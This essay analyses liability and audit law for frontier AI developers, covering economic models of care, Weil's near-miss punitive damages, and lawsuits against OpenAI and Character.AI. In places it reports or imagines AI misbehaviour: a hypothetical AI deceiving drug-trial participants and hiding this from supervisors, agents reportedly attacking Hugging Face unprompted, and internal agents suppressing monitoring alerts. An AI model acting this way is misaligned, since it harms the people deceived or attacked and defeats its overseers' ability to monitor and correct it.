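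This history suggests that a legal duty can come before a mature profession and help create it. It also shows the danger, because investors relied on audits that missed something basic, and it took a scandal to correct the method. A first scandal in AI auditing could cost much more than $19 million. A reasonable compromise is to require audits soon but forbid developers to advertise them as proof of safety. The Illinois ban on misleading statements might already prohibit some of this advertising.

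Whether there will be enough auditors depends on how deep the audits go. Auditing ten companies a year, with six people spending three months on each, would take 15 person-years. That seems possible by 2028, since METR alone already has about 35 employees. Matching every role in each development team, as Chiodo wants, would take many times more people. Limited compliance audits are therefore feasible well before audits that judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate.

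### Whether audits protect the largest companies

A $1 million audit seems too small an expense to decide which companies survive in an industry where training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though it weighs more heavily on a company that has just crossed the Illinois threshold than on one with $10 billion in revenue. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act will still look suspicious to anyone who thinks big companies like rules because their rivals can't afford to comply.

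Under Illinois's revenue threshold, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could train an extremely powerful model without having to hire an auditor. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by adding a separate test based on AI research spending. Legislators could copy that test without burdening most small developers.

The companies that signed the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which the government may later write into law. This seems a more serious threat to competition than the auditor's fee. Six companies could define their own way of working as best practice, and a rival that kept its models safe by a different method would then fail the audit.

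## How liability changes what a developer does

Under liability, developers choose their own safety methods and pay for the harm that follows. The amount they pay grows with the harm, unlike the fines in Illinois, which are capped.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard economic model of how liability affects behaviour. A developer spends x dollars on care. An accident that causes H dollars of harm then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The socially best level of care, x*, minimises the total of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)H. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar, so −p′(x*)H = 1.

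### Care under strict liability and negligence

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and the developer could pay for all of it and has four levels of care to choose from. The last column assumes that a court requires $30 million of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
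| $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 0.6% | $60 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| $30 million | 0.3% | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| $60 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $80 million | $60 million |

Society's total expected cost is lowest when the developer spends $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident it causes, so its expected cost equals society's and it also chooses to spend $30 million. To apply this rule, the court only has to measure the harm.

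Under negligence, a developer that spent $30 million owes nothing after an accident. Spending less would make it liable for the whole $10 billion, and spending more would gain it nothing, so it again chooses $30 million. This holds in general because any x below x* costs the developer x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H and therefore more than x*.

The court has to work out what reasonable care is, and the best-known method is the Hand formula. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) times the loss (L), and said that an owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL. Economists apply this test to each extra precaution. Raising spending on care from $10 million to $30 million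 costs $20 million and cuts the expected harm by $30 million, so a developer that stopped at $10 million was negligent. Raising it to $60 million would cost another $30 million and cut the expected harm by only $10 million more, so reasonable care doesn't require it.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose releasing the model would earn the developer $45 million before the costs of care and liability. Under negligence, the developer spends $30 million on care, keeps $15 million and releases the model, although other people still face $30 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would
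 also have to cover that expected harm, bringing its costs to $60 million, so it would hold the model back. If z releases bring a total benefit of b(z), a strictly liable developer stops when the benefit of one more release, b′(z), falls to x* + p(x*)H. Under negligence, it continues until b′(z) falls to x*.

A court could in principle find the release itself careless, but courts seldom ask such broad questions. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety techniques. This is a serious limitation if no known technique makes a very capable model safe, because the best precaution may then be to delay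 its release.

Strict liability has its own drawbacks. A hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to keep its computers secure, unless the law reduces payments to careless victims. Strict liability also brings more lawsuits, though each should be simpler because nobody has to prove carelessness. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. A negligence rule can lead to too much care, because a developer that can't predict what a court will call reasonable may overspend to be safe.

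### When the developer will not pay for the harm

All of this assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose instead that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and its developer has assets of $20 billion. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance, lowering the expected harm to society from $100 million to $50 million a year. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss falls only from $20 million to $10 million, and it declines the precaution. It would need more than $60 billion in assets to save more than the precaution costs.

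Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and negligence makes the problem a little less severe than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a developer with $40 billion in assets would decline a $30 million precaution that saved it only $20 million. Under negligence, it would accept, because the same precaution would free it from all liability, an expected loss of $40 million a year. This advantage depends on the court knowing that the precaution was required, and it disappears once assets fall below $30 billion.

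*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses $20 billion in damages as a practical test of whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. The leading developers are valued at much more than that, but their valuations depend largely on expected future sales and could collapse after a catastrophe.

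A developer may also escape liability because nobody can prove what caused the harm. Courts usually require the victim to show that the defendant was more likely than not the cause. Suppose criminals could have got the decisive help for an attack from any of four similar models, each made by a different developer, and nobody can tell which they used. Each developer has a 25% chance of being the cause, so none of them is liable under this rule.

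Courts have sometimes charged each company in proportion to that chance instead. If there is a 1% chance of an attack through one developer's model and a 3% chance of an attack through the others, the developer pays a quarter of H whenever an attack occurs. Its expected payment is 4% × ¼ × H, or 1% of H, which equals the expected harm from its own model. The court needs to know both probabilities to do this, and for AI it usually wouldn't.

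Another remedy is to raise the damages. If victims can successfully sue only one time in four, charging four times the harm gives the company the right incentive. In general, damages should be H/q, where H is the harm and q is the chance that the company has to pay. But if a disaster kills everyone or destroys the legal system, q is zero, and no court will be able to award damages.

### Evidence from cars, hospitals and products

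The evidence on whether liability makes people more careful is mixed. Starting in the 1970s, some American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, which restricts lawsuits between drivers. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that fatal accidents rose in those states. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund found no such increase in a 1986 reanalysis, but a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, using data from 1970 to 1998, did find one. Liability's effect is hard to detect among drivers because, as Shavell points out, they mostly take care for fear of injury or prosecution. An AI developer's staff face much less physical danger from their own product.

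In medicine, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, most of which found no significant link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military health system who could sue with those who could not. Hospitals spent about 5% less on the patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse as far as the researchers could measure. However, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable complications gradually became more common in five states after they capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005.

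The effect may be weak partly because patients rarely sue. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. A large AI accident would attract far more lawyers, though victims of small accidents might sue as rarely as the patients did.

Liability for products can even make accidents more likely. Since 1994, makers of small aircraft in the United States have mostly been free of liability once a plane is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after a plane reached that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that states' limits on liability between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. They suggested that cheaper medicines and safety equipment might explain the drop.

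These results depend on customers being able to protect themselves, which strangers harmed by an AI model mostly can't do. Industrial pollution is therefore a closer comparison. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that the subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, seemingly because they invested less in controlling them. This is good evidence for the judgment-proof problem and for the claim that companies respond to liability when strangers bear the harm. None of the studies is about an unprecedented catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about how a developer would respond to a 1 in 1,000 risk of one.

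### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil, of Touro University, proposed adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller accidents to account for disasters too large for anyone to collect on. His paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), combines these damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities. He was still presenting all three measures in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

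Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives some of them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures the participants, and they sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe when it released it, and could not have known that the deception would come to light in a drug trial instead of something much worse. Weil thinks the developer should pay for the risk of that worse outcome as well as for the injuries.

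The punitive award is set so that the developer's expected payments equal all the harm it should expect to cause. That harm consists of C_T, which courts can compensate, and N, which they can't. Ordinary damages already cover C_T, so the punitive damages must add up to N. The simplest way to divide N is in proportion to each victim's loss, C_P, which gives each victim N × C_P/C_T.

That would reward a developer for preventing any small accident, including kinds that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Weil therefore adds a weight, and Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the full formula:

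S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

S is the victim's punitive award. E_P measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of E_P across all the injuries. If that average gives larger injuries more weight, the awards still add up to N.

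*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) uses the example of the drug trial, in which a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected loss, N, is $2 billion. If the injuries are all alike, each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

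Suppose that half the harm came from the deception, with an E_P of 1, and half from ordinary mistakes in calculating doses, with an E_P of 0.2. The average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion and the others about $333 million, so the developer would have five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent dosing mistakes.

The awards could also lead the judgment-proof developer to buy the $30 million precaution it declined. It could not pay $80 billion of the $100 billion in possible harm, which at a risk of 1 in 1,000 is an expected $80 million a year. If punitive damages for near misses averaged $80 million a year, the precaution would save the developer $40 million of them by halving the risk. Adding the $10 million it saves on damages it can pay brings the total to $50 million. That equals the saving to society and exceeds the price of the precaution,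 so the developer would buy it.

But this works only if near misses are common enough. If the developer had expected a one-in-ten chance of an incident like the drug trial, an award of $2 billion would mean an expected payment of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To cover the full risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is everything the developer in the earlier example owns. Weil's definition of C_T as expected harm produces the $20 billion award, but his suggestion that courts could simply estimate the harm the system has actually done would produce the $2 billion one.

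Weil accepts the general limit. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would put the limit at $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. A model that behaved well until it could do great damage might produce no near misses at all. A developer could also prevent embarrassing small accidents without addressing the larger danger. E_P is meant to discourage this, but it has no effect if no small accidents remain to sue over.

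### Whether courts could make such awards

One objection is that juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Changing the 0.2% in Weil's example to 0.02% cuts the award from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. METR's analyses of how fast Anthropic was improving its models also differed widely, even though METR could measure this.

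Weil suggests starting with model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, one set would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing harm that way, and another the chance that a capable model would do so. The jury would then decide what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have believed at the time of release. Weil points out that regulators also have to judge how large the risks are, and must do so before a particular system has failed in a particular way. He told Filan that juries need only be right on average, because the developer's expectations are what matter.

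This last reply is weaker when the developer has limited assets. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $20 billion would pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, an average of $12.5 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that accidents related to a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and that awards based on them would give developers little information about which risks to reduce. It proposes that the government charge developers for the risk in advance.

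The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages according to how many danger signs on a checklist an accident met, leaving juries less discretion. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks many of the signs would still require judgement, though he told Filan that a good formula in legislation would be valuable.

The constitutional objection seems harder to answer. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would be lawful, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. The court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and in 2007 the court ruled that juries may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. Developers would surely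 argue that this ruling also bars punishing them for a risk to everyone on Earth.

Existing law also generally requires proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which victims of an AI accident could rarely provide. Weil calls these barriers formidable but replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that punitive damages can properly be used to add deterrence when other damages would deter too little. However, state courts and legislatures cannot override the federal Constitution.

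Strict liability on its own faces a lower barrier. American courts already apply it to uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even with reasonable care, such as blasting. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, so the remaining dispute is whether it is dangerous enough. Shavell (2024) would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

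Damages could also come too late, since judges may take years to settle new rules. Weil agrees and wants legislation early, because a developer responds to the damages it expects before anyone has to pay them. A tax on large models would work sooner, but it would charge careful and careless developers of the same size the same amount. Liability is less likely to influence a developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible and so expects no damages. For this case, Weil relies on the insurance requirement, since the developer would also have to convince an insurer that a catastrophe is impossible.

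### Innovation and open release

Weil argues that liability slows innovation only when the risks begin to rival the benefits, and that innovation should slow then. This would be right if the developer received all the benefits. Suppose the release that earns the developer $45 million also brings $40 million in benefits to people who don't pay for them. The total benefit of $85 million exceeds the $60 million cost, but strict liability would still stop the release, while negligence would allow it. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits directly, which is sensible if the government can identify them.

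Studies have found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs encouraged companies to develop new products, while very high ones discouraged it. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt and patients sued its supplier, DuPont, which had provided a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Large suppliers withdrew from the market, and new patents for implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. A frontier developer that supplies thousands of small businesses is in a similar position to DuPont, though it has more control over how safe its product is.

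Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, is harder to fit into a liability system because the developer can't recall the model or monitor its use. The Future of Life Institute's template bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make the developer strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even from a version that someone else had modified. A developer might reasonably decide never to publish a frontier model on those terms. Open release spreads the benefits of AI and reduces the largest companies' power, so whether that decision would be a loss depends on how dangerous the model is.

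The bill applies only to harms such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and leaves smaller accidents to existing law. It would let victims recover damages without proving what went on inside the company, which is an improvement for a $5 billion accident. But a developer with $20 billion would still be unable to pay the full damages for a $100 billion accident.

Even Weil's scheme would miss some of the indirect harm from open release. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its published models to make a weapon. But if publishing the model helped rivals catch up, and the resulting race led another company to rush out a dangerous system, nobody could successfully sue Meta. Weil suggests this may justify regulating open release directly.

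### The case for negligence and regulation

The fullest recent defence of negligence is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, and he thinks almost no court would accept that result. Weil's version of strict liability is narrower because it applies only to harm that comes from the dangerous nature of the activity, but courts would still have to decide which kinds of help it covers.

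Ramakrishnan also values negligence because it can cover more conduct than product liability. It can cover a developer that lets thieves copy its model or uses a dangerous model carelessly inside the company, whereas product liability may apply only to something the developer sold. To help victims who can't see inside the company, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This answers much of the Future of Life Institute's argument that victims cannot prove negligence, at least for failures that obvious. It would help a hospital less if criminals attacked it using a model that did just what they asked.

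Ramakrishnan's most worrying point is that liability of any kind can discourage a developer from investigating dangers, because its written findings may become evidence against it. Weil's awards could make this worse, because they depend partly on what the developer knew. They also depend on what it should have known, which limits how much a developer gains by staying ignorant, but a jury can hardly blame a company for missing a risk that nobody has discovered. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating their risks properly.

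Weil doubts that regulation could be the main way to reduce AI risk, because regulators would need to know both how large the risks are and what to do about them. A liable developer, by contrast, has a reason to look for safety measures that nobody has invented yet. Weil accepts regulation as a supplement, for example to protect models from foreign governments' hackers, and wants any such law to state that it preserves victims' right to sue.

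Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with regulation suggests using each for a different size of harm. Liability works better where companies know more about their risks than officials do, and regulation works better where companies couldn't pay for the harm or victims couldn't sue. Frontier developers do know more than officials, but they couldn't pay for the largest harms. For a $1 billion accident, the threat of damages is probably enough to make a developer look for the right precaution. For the $100 billion accident, ordinary damages would not be enough, but a regulator that had been told about the $30 million precaution could require it.

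## What developers can be sued for today

Damages can make a developer careful only if victims can win them, and American courts have barely begun to decide when victims can. Two examples raise most of the disputed questions. In the first, a patient with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to come off his medicine, follows the schedule it gives him and has a serious seizure. In the second, criminals use an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers.

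Cases like the patient's are already in court. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a user says the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

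### What the patient must prove

In a negligence case, the patient has to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law compensates. Duty and damage should be fairly easy to prove, because a company normally owes its users reasonable care against physical injury, and a seizure is a physical injury.

Breach is harder to prove. He might argue that a reasonable developer would have tested what its chatbot tells people about stopping medicines, or made it refer them to a doctor. To show what the company did, he needs its internal test results, which he would get through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects discovery to be "the real battleground" in the suits against OpenAI. Discovery gives victims some of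 the access auditors want, but only after someone has been hurt.

The developer will dispute causation by arguing that the user might have stopped the medicine anyway, or found a similar schedule on a website. The saved conversation is unusually good evidence on this point because it records what he asked, what he said about his health and what the chatbot answered, a kind of record few patients have of a talk with their doctor.

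In a product liability case, the patient must prove a defect instead of a breach. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, allows two ways of proving a design defect. The patient can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused his injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way greatly helps a patient who lacks access to the company's internal information. Many other states require the patient to identify a safer design that the company could have used.

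The best-known California case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents argue that the chatbot failed the consumer test (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also suggest a safer design, saying that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If so, OpenAI can hardly argue that the safeguard was impossible, but it could still argue that cutting off a suicidal user is itself harmful.

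Developers may also argue that defect law doesn't fit a language model, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. This objection seems weak against most of these claims, since a court can see that a safeguard was missing without knowing why the model produced that answer.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law covers products and generally doesn't cover services. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review. If the court agrees, the patient would lose his product liability claim but could still sue for negligence.

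The leading ruling comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, so strict product liability didn't apply, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) stresses that Conway treated the app as a product only where the defect lay in its design, and excluded the ideas and expressions it contained. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that courts had already begun to reason this way about social media platforms.

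The families suing OpenAI have framed their complaints to fit that distinction. In the petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they object to three features that OpenAI chose: a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels.

The patient who received one bad schedule is in a weaker position, because his complaint looks like one about content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they relied on it to decide what to eat and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested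 that software might be like the charts. A medicine schedule worked out for one patient is more like a chart than an encyclopedia. The patient would probably still do better to attack the chatbot's design, for example by arguing that it should never produce such a schedule without first telling the user to see a doctor.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism).

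Other judges may well disagree. People use chatbots to get information and opinions, and a law that banned chatbots from criticising the government would raise a free-speech problem. But even if the output is speech, the developer could still be liable. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. They forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court held that creating the danger with words did not entitle the station to First Amendment protection.

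Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum that hosts a user's bad medical advice. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is hard to argue that someone else provided them. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, and according to National Law Review, the defence is unlikely to succeed. A developer would have the best chance with it if the chatbot had copied the medicine schedule word for word from a website.

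### When a criminal comes in between

The hospital has a harder case to win than the patient because it never used the model, and because the criminals' decision to attack came between the developer's actions and the damage. Courts don't usually require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and an unforeseeable crime breaks the chain of causation.

A foreseeable crime often doesn't break the chain of causation. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder, because the lock was there to keep intruders out. The hospital could make the same argument if the developer's tests had shown that the agent could break into hospital networks, or if the developer's safety framework had listed such attacks as a threat.

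In a federal case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. One complaint about the shooting claims negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they should know is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see far more of what a customer is planning than a gun shop can.

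Suicide raises a similar problem, because courts have often treated it as an act that breaks the chain of causation. The families therefore need to show that the deaths were foreseeable. Messages in which a user told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts are strong evidence of foreseeability.

If an agent attacks a company without a human telling it to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, there is no criminal to blame. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

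Even if the hospital proved all of this, it might recover little. American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial loss in negligence and product liability cases if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover the trade they lost when residents moved away. Courts disagree about whether wiped data counts as damaged property. Patients who were physically harmed during the shutdown could sue, but the hospital might have to pay to restore its own computers. Most of the harm from cyberattacks is financial, so this is a serious gap.

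### The leading cases

| Case | Main claims | What a court has decided | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Most claims could go ahead (May 2025) | The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | One judge should handle it together with similar suits (February 2026) | Pending |
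| California's suit against OpenAI | Public nuisance, deception | Nothing yet | Filed 16 November |
| Nonprofits' suit against five AI companies | Unfair competition | Nothing yet | Filed 12 November |

None of these rulings found that a chatbot was defective or that it caused a death. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and decided only that they would support a claim if proven. In July 2025, Conway also refused to let the companies appeal early, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

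Conway let Garcia pursue Google as well as Character Technologies, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. A frontier developer that sells its model to other companies could face the same argument.

In the Raine case, the court put twelve suits against OpenAI under common management, which OpenAI supported and Raine's father opposed. The order also paused further arguments about whether the complaints were legally sound, which delayed an answer on whether ChatGPT is a product. By December the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and ChatGPT's status as a product was still a central question.

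Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's defence to the Raine suit cites misuse and limits on its liability. Misuse is a weaker defence when the company could have predicted it, and it is hard to call a teenager's conversation about suicide unpredictable after so many similar cases. Courts are also reluctant to let a company use its terms of service to escape responsibility for physical injury, and the hospital never agreed to any terms.

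Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a procedural ruling from April 2026 that is less important than it sounds. The judge decided only that the federal case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, did not have to wait for a similar case in state court.

### Suits by states and campaigners

A state that sues can avoid several of the problems victims face in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had already sued in June. To win on deception, a state mostly has to compare what the company said with what it knew. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, or that a particular conversation caused a particular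 death.

California's suit against OpenAI focuses on the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

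Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or use of property. Courts disagree about how far it reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court partly upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Suing in California helps Bonta, but the paint companies had promoted a product that was poisoning children, whereas much of his case concerns harm that could happen.

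Some of the complaint's evidence comes from OpenAI itself, including the company's report in October that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its finding, in a later research paper, that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such research as evidence could discourage it, as Ramakrishnan warned, but a court deciding whether a company acted responsibly can't easily ignore written evidence that the company knew of a danger.

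In their lawsuit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits ask a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve AI and trying to build superintelligence.

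The advocacy groups first have to show that they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Identifying a law that the companies are breaking by training a model is harder. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and they quote the executives' own warnings. But Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" is about the whole technology, and doesn't show that Anthropic's next model would be unlawful. A judge is much more likely to restrict a specific practice than to stop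 the whole industry.

### Who can enforce the frontier safety laws

The main frontier safety laws in Illinois and New York expressly rule out a private right of action, so an injured person can't sue over a breach of them, and leave enforcement to the attorney general, according to WSGR Data Advisor. California's SB 53 has no such express bar, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. It also lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for whistleblowing.

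If the hospital learned that the developer had ignored its own safety framework, in Illinois it could report this to the attorney general. It might also use the breach as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. The laws could help victims indirectly, by making developers write down what they consider careful behaviour. A published audit report that found a material deviation would be even more useful to the hospital's lawyers.

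Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has let someone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its requirements include having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It probably wouldn't cover the epilepsy patient's bad schedule.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still arguing about. The revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A chatbot already on sale by that date may be covered later, because a substantial update counts as putting it on the market again.

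The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The patient would first present enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical answers, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. It would also presume a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

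If the patient proved a defect, the court would presume that it caused his seizure if such defects typically cause seizures. If the technology made proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he would only have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions. Together they considerably reduce the information problem, because hiding the evidence would no longer help the developer.

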